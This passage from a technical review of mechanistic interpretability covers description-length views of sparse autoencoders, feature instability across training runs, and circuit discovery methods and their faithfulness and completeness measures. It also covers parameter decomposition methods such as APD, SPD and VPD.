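| L0 with two features | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0 with three features | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Bits with two features | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits with three features | 0.954 | 0.598 |

Splitting reduces L0 in both cases, because one feature replaces two whenever A and B occur together. But it lengthens the code when A and B are independent, and saves bits only when they occur together more than about 2.5% of the time.

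A dictionary with a higher L0 can also need fewer bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example with the concepts "animal" and "bird". A conventional SAE would have one feature for birds and another for all other animals, and never use both at once. A hierarchical code first sends whether there is an animal and, only if there is one, whether it is a bird. If half of all inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds, the hierarchical code has an L0 of 0.75 and needs 1.5 bits, while the conventional SAE has an L0 of 0.5 and needs 1.62 bits.

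Minimising description length (MDL) does not always stop an SAE from learning unwanted combinations of features. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one. If every input has one colour and one shape, all equally likely, then coding each feature separately takes 5.51 bits with six features and 4.53 with nine. MDL therefore favours the nine combinations, as does L0. A code that took into account that each input has only one colour and one shape would need 3.17 bits in either case. The result therefore depends on which relations between features the code can express.

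Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study the conflict between short codes and features that each stand for one concept. They measure code length by L0. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions of length one always occur together, and the SAE may use only one feature. A feature for either concept leaves a squared error of 1, while a feature that merges them leaves none. In general, an SAE that must keep concepts apart can never have a better trade-off between L0 and error than one that may mix them, because adding a constraint cannot improve an optimum. In their toy model, which is more informative, the size of the penalty depends on how often concepts occur together. The best code for a network's activations may therefore merge two such concepts even if the network represents them separately.

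Some concepts may not fit a single direction. The angles of a curve, for example, form a continuous range, which an SAE has to cover with many separate features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on together. This can save bits because the sender identifies each block only once. Two features from a dictionary of 16,384 take 2 × (14 + 7) = 42 bits, while one of 8,192 two-direction blocks takes 13 bits to identify and 16 for two signed strengths, or 29 in total. On DINOv3, an image model, block dictionaries described activations more compactly than SAEs, typically with two to four dimensions per concept. In synthetic data with known curved factors, the blocks recovered 93 to 97% of each factor's variance, and a TopK SAE about 53%. Here the blocks gave both a shorter code and better recovery of the true parts because their structure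 matched how the data was generated.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

If the best code revealed the network's own parts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

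SAEs with about 131,000 entries on an MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 entries on the small open model Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even among nine of these Pythia SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a feature's interpretability does not show that the network must use it. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

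Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later found more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of runs, though most recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose may come from the matching rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. They also used a different model and a smaller dictionary than the Llama one.

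They found that unstable features matter less than stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far less, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Explanations of unstable features also mentioned substrings much more often (38.9% against 11.3%). Together, the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space, which suggests that each SAE had learned different axes within it. This is a reasonable argument against the view that unstable features are noise, although the region is fairly large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768.

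If activations spread evenly in all directions over a plane, every pair of perpendicular axes gives the same error and the same code length, so description length cannot be used to choose between them.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE, such as one that responded to "make sure", tended to reduce its reconstruction error because they added information it had missed. Features similar to existing ones tended to increase the error because they duplicated information already present.

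They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 entries, to see whether large-dictionary features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. The second SAE had 2,304 entries, used about four of them for each feature, and explained 55% of the variance. Given explanations of these parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time. Because the parts leave much of the variance unexplained, the result shows that many features can be divided but not that these parts are the basic ones.

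The clearest evidence that description length and error are not enough to tell whether an SAE has found the true features comes from synthetic data, where those features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 entries and a target L0 of 20. With B = 7, the formula gives each the same length, about 373 bits, and each explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. This failure is not inevitable, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

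### Random networks

An SAE may also pick up structure that comes from the text rather than from what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled feature, and the researchers scored each explanation by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the explanation scores and reconstruction measures were similar for trained and random networks. Explanations did little better than chance in a control that replaced each token's usual embedding with fresh random noise.

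They suggest that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and that random layers may preserve or even amplify this sparsity. If so, the SAE could be describing the random network correctly, since such a network does transform its input. However, features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Explanation scores alone don't capture this difference. The gap in scores was wider for the smallest models.

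Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B but kept each dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Explained variance fell by about 6%, and these SAEs scored almost the same as fully trained ones on standard benchmarks. The constraint still leaves room for learning, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and reach 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point.

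### What the error leaves out

Two SAEs with the same L0 and the same squared error can lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives a minimal example with two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction stretches the first to (1.5, 0), and another stretches the second to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per activation. But refitting a ridge probe to either reconstruction changes its predictions only for a label that depends on the stretched activation.

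Deshpande therefore added a term to the SAE's loss that penalises changes in the predictions of refitted ridge probes. In three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, this reduced the changes by 10.6 to 11.4% with no increase in reconstruction error. But when the new SAEs' reconstructions replaced GPT-2's own activations, the model's accuracy on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary SAEs. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features also did slightly worse. An SAE can therefore do better on one of three aims while doing worse on another: keeping information available to a new probe, keeping it usable by the existing network, and concentrating it in a few features.

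Lowering reconstruction error can make individual features less dependable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature that is active on a text stays active when the text is reworded. For rare features in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the rate at which they stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. The SAE's width had little effect on this rate. Many rare features are barely in the top k, so a small change in wording can let another feature displace them.

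### Training on what the network does

Part of the problem is that squared error measures distance in activation space, regardless of how later layers use the activations. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the rest of the frozen network runs on the SAE's reconstruction during training, and the loss includes the difference between the resulting output probabilities and the original ones. This fits easily into the MDL account, because Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be a limit on next-token prediction loss instead of on distance.

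End-to-end training trains the SAE to preserve what the network uses. Its training runs were also robust across two seeds, though Paulo and Belrose note that earlier findings of stability came from smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. But it cannot remove the ambiguity between sets of axes, because two dictionaries that produce the same reconstruction also produce the same network output, whatever features they use.

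Transcoders change the task as well, since they have to predict an MLP's output from its input. According to Quirke and colleagues, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that transcoder features had higher interpretability scores on average than SAE features. Transcoders sometimes reconstructed less well, but adding a direct linear path from input to output fixed this:

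ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

A transcoder describes a computation, which answers the objection that an SAE only recodes its result. The description length should then count only the transcoder's weights, because a receiver who has the transcoder and the MLP's input x can compute which features are active. For GPT-2 small, a transcoder with 25,000 features has about 38 million weights even without the linear path, while the MLP it approximates has about 4.7 million. Although few features are active on any one input, the transcoder is about eight times longer than the original MLP as a description of the whole layer.

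## Circuit discovery as a small subgraph for a behaviour

Circuit discovery keeps the network's own attention heads and MLPs, rather than replacing a layer with a new model as a transcoder does, and looks for the few connections between them that matter for one narrow behaviour. The usual example is indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this, and many later methods use their circuit as a test case.

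### The graph and the patched run

The running vector that each head or MLP reads is a sum, so one can treat each earlier component's contribution as a separate edge. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the final output. Each earlier component has three edges to a head: one to its queries and one to its keys, which together determine where the head attends, and one to its values, which determine what it copies. Counted this way, the network has 32,491 edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the same count.

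Testing a set of edges takes a pair of inputs. The clean input is the original sentence, and the corrupted input has the same form but lacks the information that determines the answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John", the one who gives the drink, to a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. They first run the network on the corrupted sentence and store the output z′ of every component. They then run it on the clean sentence, but give each node v the input

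Σ_u [ i_uv z_u + (1 − i_uv) z′_u ]

where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Edges in the circuit carry the output z_u from the current run, and all other edges carry the stored values. With every edge in the circuit, this is an ordinary run on the clean sentence. With none, it is a run on the corrupted one.

The score is usually the logit difference, which is the network's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", both taken before the softmax. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. If b is the full network's score on clean inputs, b′ its score on corrupted inputs and m the score of the patched run, then

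faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

For example, with b = 3.5, b′ = 0.5 and m = 2.9, faithfulness is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. A circuit that leaves out components that lower the right answer's score might reach m = 4.1, for a faithfulness of 1.2. The target is therefore 1, not the highest possible value. Another option is to compare the whole output distributions of the circuit and the full model by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. This measure cannot exceed 1.

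Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 heads. Some detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from John. The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's score at 87% of the full network's, using a simpler ratio that doesn't subtract b′.

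### Three ways of choosing edges

Nobody can test every subset of 32,491 edges, so automated methods take shortcuts. ACDC, from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tries the edges one at a time. It starts with the full graph G and permanently deletes an edge from the current subgraph H if

D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

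Because the threshold applies to each deletion separately, small losses can add up. With τ = 0.01, a hundred deletions could raise the divergence by almost 1. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC visits edges. On the greater-than task, where the network completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier work had found by hand. But ACDC must run the network at least once for every edge, and CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million.

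Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of patching every edge at once from gradients. If the loss L is the negative of the score, the estimate for the edge from u to v is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(x)

EAP multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, which takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is wrong when the gradient at the clean input x doesn't reflect how the loss changes between the clean and corrupted values. For example, suppose the score is min(a, 1), where a is an edge's value, and a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge an importance of zero.

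EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over n points between the corrupted input x′ and the clean input:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/n) Σ_{k=1}^{n} ∇_v L(x′ + (k/n)(x − x′))

Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which give an estimate of 0.6 if a grows in proportion to the input. More steps bring the estimate close to the correct value of 1. After scoring the edges, Hanna and colleagues keep a chosen number with large absolute scores. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" followed by "are"), EAP circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful, but EAP-IG circuits were not. On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the logit difference, whereas circuits based on real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

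A third approach judges all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replace each i_uv with a number between 0 and 1 and train these numbers by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. Their aim is to minimise

E[ D_KL(p_G ‖ p_C) ] subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

where |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the network, and c is the target sparsity. An L0 penalty enforces the target, and at the end they round each number to 0 or 1. On a version of indirect object identification with many sentence templates, their circuit matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, 0.04% of the edges were enough to match the model's performance on a logic task, but that is still around 1,500 edges for a person to make sense of.

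| Method | How it judges an edge | What sets the circuit's size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Deletes it and measures the change in output | The threshold τ |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Estimates the effect of patching it from gradients | The number of edges to keep |
| Edge Pruning | Trains a mask over all edges together | The target sparsity c |

With all of these methods, fewer edges usually mean lower faithfulness. Even at a fixed faithfulness, an edge count is an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because a better search might find a smaller one. Khadka trained a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small. On a simple syllogism task that the agent had not trained on, it found a circuit with 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826. After a little training on the task, it found one with 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.920. Both circuits came from the same network,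 so much of the first circuit's size was due to the search.

One recent method applies a sparsity penalty without any patching. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, predict each component's activation from those of earlier components by linear regression, and minimise

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where X holds the activations and the nonzero entries of A are the edges. On a benchmark of circuits, this was about as accurate as EAP-IG and cheaper to run. But the error term measures how well components predict one another, not how well the circuit reproduces the output, so an edge could reflect a correlation that the network never uses, as with a probe.

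### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still miss part of what the network does. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical paths, either of which can produce the answer alone. If the score is 1 when at least one path works and 0 otherwise, a circuit containing only one of the paths still scores 1.

| Circuit | Its score | Its score without path 1 | Full network's score without path 1 |
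|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both paths | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Path 1 on its own is perfectly faithful, but the network also uses path 2. Wang and colleagues therefore require *completeness*, which means that the circuit C and the full network M should respond alike to damage. If F is the average score, then

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. For path 1 alone, removing path 1 makes this gap 1.

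*Minimality* requires every component to be necessary. One might test this by removing components one at a time, but with both paths in the circuit, no single removal changes the score, so every component would look superfluous. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether there is some set K of other components whose removal makes the component v matter, so that

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. With path 2 removed, every part of path 1 matters.

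A search that rewards faithfulness and penalises edges will stop at path 1, because path 2 adds edges without improving faithfulness, even though completeness requires both paths. If size doesn't count, the whole network is the best circuit, since it is perfectly faithful and complete. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, cite a proposal to look for circuits on the frontier between faithfulness, completeness and description length, where no circuit can improve on one without getting worse on another.

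This kind of circuit search tends to miss backup heads and negative heads, and GPT-2 small has both. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Negative heads push the output away from the right answer, so leaving them out can improve the score. ACDC never recovered them when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very low thresholds. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads was about as faithful as Wang and colleagues' full circuit, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

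The full circuit is not complete either. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested only some. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, but when they searched for subsets with large gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score. The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, they found a setting in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original.

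### What the edge count leaves out

An edge count measures parsimony, but identifying an edge doesn't explain what passes along it. The circuit's 26 heads contain about 5.1 million weights. The circuit also relies on the network's MLPs, which contain about 57 million more and which Wang and colleagues left in place when isolating the circuit. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the network could no longer do the task.

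The behaviour can be described much more briefly as finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues reached this description through further experiments on the heads. For example, to check that name movers copy names, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. ACDC and Khadka's agent automate the search for edges but not this interpretation, so they return only a list of connections.

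A circuit can't be run by itself in place of the original network, because the patched run needs a replacement value for every edge outside the circuit. With corrupted inputs, those values come from a run of the full network. Conmy and colleagues note that their techniques generally slow the network down. The size of a circuit doesn't count the replacement values, just as the codelength in MDL probing doesn't count the activations, which the receiver is given.

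The replacement values also determine what the circuit has to account for. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. This average preserves the grammar and the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't need to include the components that compute those. It removes the information that one name occurs twice. If they had averaged over the original sentences, in which a name always occurs twice, the average would have kept that information, and the heads that detect the repetition could have looked unnecessary.

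Miller and colleagues list six choices of this kind, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges and whether to replace values with zeros, averages or values from another input. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination. They conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation. Conmy and colleagues found an extreme case in two small transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced values with zeros, but it performed poorly with values from corrupted inputs. A circuit's edge count therefore depends on the network, the inputs and the choice of replacement, so comparing two circuits' sizes is fair only if they share all three.

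### Resampling and single sentences

If a circuit describes a behaviour rather than a particular dataset, it should stay much the same when the researcher draws new examples. EAP-IG circuits often change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of this to its scoring. Let aᵏ be an edge's value after k of the n steps from the corrupted to the clean input, and let gᵏ be the gradient of the score with respect to that value. EAP-IG and their own method, CEAP, then give the edge these scores:

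EAP-IG: (aⁿ − a⁰)/n · Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} gᵏ

CEAP: Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} gᵏ (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the edge's value moves during that step. This quantity is called conductance. In Wu and colleagues' example, the output is the sum of the contributions of two edges, A and B, and the input moves in three steps:

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
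| Movement in each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient in each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| True effect on the output | 0.67 | 1 |
| EAP-IG score | 1.11 | 1 |
| CEAP score | 0.67 | 1 |

EAP-IG ranks A above B because it doesn't account for A moving most when its gradient is zero. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, as it is here. A transformer's layers interact, so the proof doesn't guarantee that conductance will find a better circuit in one.

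The stability test covered four models and three tasks, with four sets of 1,000 examples for each task and a circuit found for each set. Overlap was measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's but were not consistently more faithful. Better scoring therefore removes some of the instability without reliably bringing the circuit closer to the network's behaviour.

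Faithfulness can also look wildly unstable from one sentence to the next. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1. For one subject–verb sentence, it was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. They argue that such extremes come mostly from dividing by a very small number. Take two invented sentences:

| | Full network's change in score, b − b′ | Circuit's change, m − b′ | Difference | Unfaithfulness |
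|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 10 |

The circuit is closer to the network on sentence 2, but its unfaithfulness is fifty times as high. In Wu and colleagues' data, sentences with a small change in score also tended to have high unfaithfulness, although their undivided difference was usually smaller.

Besides division, another cause is that when the change in score is small, the important edges contribute much less than usual while the minor ones contribute nearly as much. A circuit with a fixed number of edges then captures a smaller share of the total. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling.

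They recommend adding up the changes over all sentences before dividing. For the two sentences above, this gives 0.455/0.505, or about 0.90, so the unfaithfulness is 0.10. Averaging the two sentences' separate unfaithfulness values gives 5.1. Adding first keeps a tiny denominator from dominating the result, but it also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they partly do here.

### Different circuits for different wordings

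Wu and colleagues regard rephrasing as a more serious problem. They took 1,000 subject–verb sentences built from many templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [noun] that the [nouns]", and identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence individually. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they tried and in Pythia-160M, though the greater-than templates mostly formed a continuum instead of separate groups.

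A task may not have one short description if its templates use different circuits. If two templates each need 800 edges and their circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.1, the circuits share about 145 edges, and covering both templates takes about 1,455. Keeping only the 800 edges with the highest average scores across both templates would give a shorter circuit, but it would leave out edges that one template or the other needs.

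Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, since those templates could still share a few circuits, as the two groups in the subject–verb task suggest. Low overlap also doesn't prove that a circuit fails on other wordings. Hanna and colleagues found that moderate overlap was a poor guide to whether one task's circuit worked on another task, and that circuits for three very differently worded versions of the greater-than task worked well on each other's prompts. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found that a circuit for prompts with worked examples also performed well on prompts with instructions, and vice versa.

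Wu and colleagues report one direct failure of a circuit to transfer between sentences. They applied the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" to a sentence beginning "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular verb. The full network favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability, and the second sentence's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, but the circuit from the first sentence favoured the wrong form by 0.22. They interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. However, the corrupted sentence in this pair calls for a plural verb, so a circuit that carried no information would probably have favoured the wrong form as well. The result shows that the circuit did not transfer, but not that it reversed the behaviour.

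A network trained to use few connections might have to handle all templates with one circuit. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, and found smaller task circuits in them than in dense models. Wu and colleagues tested these models on two Python tasks, closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". They compared circuits containing about 5.2% of each model's edges. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for different templates of the same task.

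| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Overlap increases as the sparse models get sparser. But the sparse model closest to the dense one in test loss, with 3.7 million nonzero weights, has no more overlap than the dense model on either task. Overlap between circuits for different tasks also increases with sparsity, by about as much as overlap between quotation-mark templates, so the sparser models may just be reusing the same few components for unrelated purposes. Smaller circuits for each template do not by themselves give a single circuit for the task.

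Wu and colleagues regard separate circuits as a failure of compression in the network. A person can solve every version of the task with one procedure, so a model that uses several has not found the shortest solution. If they are right, an accurate description of the network has to include all of these redundant circuits, and a single short circuit would make the network look simpler than it is. Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, but researchers still lack a principled way to tell which templates belong to the same task.

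## Parameter decomposition as a short description of the weights in use

A circuit of attention heads does not explain the weights inside each head, and SAEs describe only activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says that reading activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. Parameter decomposition therefore splits up the weights.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason, which concerns the length of the description. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by one matrix. A transcoder can describe this layer with more and more features, each active more rarely. Every new feature adds connections to the features of neighbouring layers, so the description keeps growing even though the layer is simple. Parameter decomposition allows less of this growth because its parts must sum to the layer's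 weights, and any extra part changes the sum unless another part compensates.

### A code for the parts in use

Braun and colleagues introduce attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They assume that a network needs only some of its mechanisms on any one input, and they look for parts that allow a short description of which ones it needs.

The cost of a part depends on its rank. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ measures how far the incoming activation points along v and writes that amount along u. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. If there are C parts, it takes log₂ C bits to identify one, plus α bits for the strength of each of its rank-one pieces. The description length for an input x is then

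L(x) = Σ_{c in use on x} (log₂ C + α r_c)

where r_c is the rank of part c, added up over all the network's weight matrices. This resembles the formula for SAEs, L0 (B + log₂ D), except that several pieces can share one index.

The formula also determines when two pieces should form one part. Suppose C is 1,024, α is 7, and two rank-one parts are each used on 100 inputs. Sending them separately takes 200 × 17 = 3,400 bits. Sending them as a single rank-two part takes 10 + 14 = 24 bits on every input that needs either. If they occur together on 80 inputs, the merged part takes 120 × 24 = 2,880 bits, so merging saves bits. If they occur together on only 40, it takes 160 × 24 = 3,840 bits, so they should stay separate. A larger α favours smaller parts. With α = 0, everything merges into one part, which is the original network.

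A short code is worthless if the parts have nothing to do with the network, so Braun and colleagues add a term that ties their sum to its weights θ:

‖θ − Σ_c P_c‖² + β · (number of parts in use) + α · (total rank of those parts)

Only the last two terms come from the code length. Both are counts, so APD trains with substitutes for them, as SAE training does for L0. It estimates from gradients how much each part affects the output, keeps the k parts with the largest effects, and trains those k to reproduce the network's output on their own. Instead of rank, it penalises Σ|λ|^p, where the λ are each part's singular values (the strengths of its rank-one pieces) and p is below 1.

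APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. It was too computationally demanding for real networks because every part was as large as the whole network. It also worked only when the researchers chose k and the other settings carefully.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces SPD, a more stable version of APD that needs less compute. SPD uses rank-one parts that each belong to a single weight matrix. It replaces APD's gradient estimates and fixed k with a trained function that predicts how important each part is on each input. It then shrinks the unimportant parts by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. On a toy network with a 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle, where APD had failed, SPD had 20 parts available for that matrix and used two. In an earlier experiment, APD had split one output matrix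 into about 100 parts, one for each input feature, whereas SPD found 50 rank-one pieces that work together as one part. The SPD paper attributes APD's result to a poor choice of k, so the apparent number of mechanisms depended partly on that setting.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

The step to a language model came with Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as

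W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

There can be more parts than W has rows or columns, which lets VPD separate computations on concepts in superposition. Δ is whatever the parts do not cover. A penalty on its squared size keeps it small, and VPD always treats it as unimportant.

A second network, the causal importance function, reads the original network's activations and gives each part a number g_c between 0 and 1 at each token. At 1, the network needs the whole part. At 0, it should be possible to remove any amount of the part without affecting the output. To test these predictions, VPD picks a number r_c between 0 and 1 for each part and multiplies the part by the mask

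m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

A part with g_c = 1 stays fully on regardless of r_c, while a part with g_c = 0 can be anywhere between fully on and fully off. VPD then runs the network with the masked weights, and the loss is the KL divergence between the masked network's output and the original network's output.

There are too many combinations of masks to test them all, so VPD chooses r in two ways. It samples one set of masks at random, as SPD does, and chooses the other adversarially, using gradient ascent on r to maximize the divergence. With random masks alone, the average divergence can be low even though some particular combination ruins the output.

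Two further losses keep the description short. Let s_c be the sum of |g_c|^p over the N token positions in a batch, which is roughly the number of positions that need part c. Then

minimality loss = (1/N) Σ_c s_c

frequency loss = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

The minimality loss stands in for L0. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the loss closer to a plain count.

The frequency loss discourages a rank-one part from doing two unrelated jobs on different inputs. If the part is needed at 512 positions, 256 for each job, splitting it in two leaves the minimality loss unchanged. But the frequency loss, before division by N, falls from about 4,609 to 4,099, which favors the split in VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues also give a coding argument for the logarithm. Rounding the numbers in a part does more total damage if more inputs use it, so a frequently used part needs more precision,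 and the extra bits grow with the logarithm of its number of uses. They say, however, that they arrived at this loss largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice.

| Method | What a part is | How it finds the parts in use | What it does with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Weights for the whole network | Gradient estimates and a fixed k | Removes them all together |
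| SPD | A rank-one piece of one matrix | A trained function | Shrinks them by random amounts |
| VPD | A rank-one piece of one matrix | A trained function | Shrinks them by random and by adversarial amounts |

### One made-up part per input

The masks are meant to exclude a decomposition, described by Bushnaq and colleagues, that reconstructs the network's weights perfectly but explains nothing about them. For every input x in the training data, this decomposition has an invented set of weights θ_x that gives the right output on x. Each θ_x has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One more part, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, is labelled unimportant on every input. The parts sum exactly to the network's weights, and each input uses a single part. But the result is a lookup table, which one could build without examining the network's weights except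 to compute the remainder.

A network with weights (3, 2) and output 3x₁ + 2x₂ shows this. It gives 5 on the input (1, 1) and 7 on (1, 2). The invented part (5, 0) gives the correct output on the first input, and the invented part (7, 0) does so on the second. Subtracting both parts from the weights leaves (3, 2) − (12, 0) = (−9, 2).

| Parts left on | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
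| All three | 5 | 7 |
| The input's own part | 5 | 7 |
| Its own part and the other input's part | 12 | 12 |
| Its own part and the remainder | −2 | 2 |

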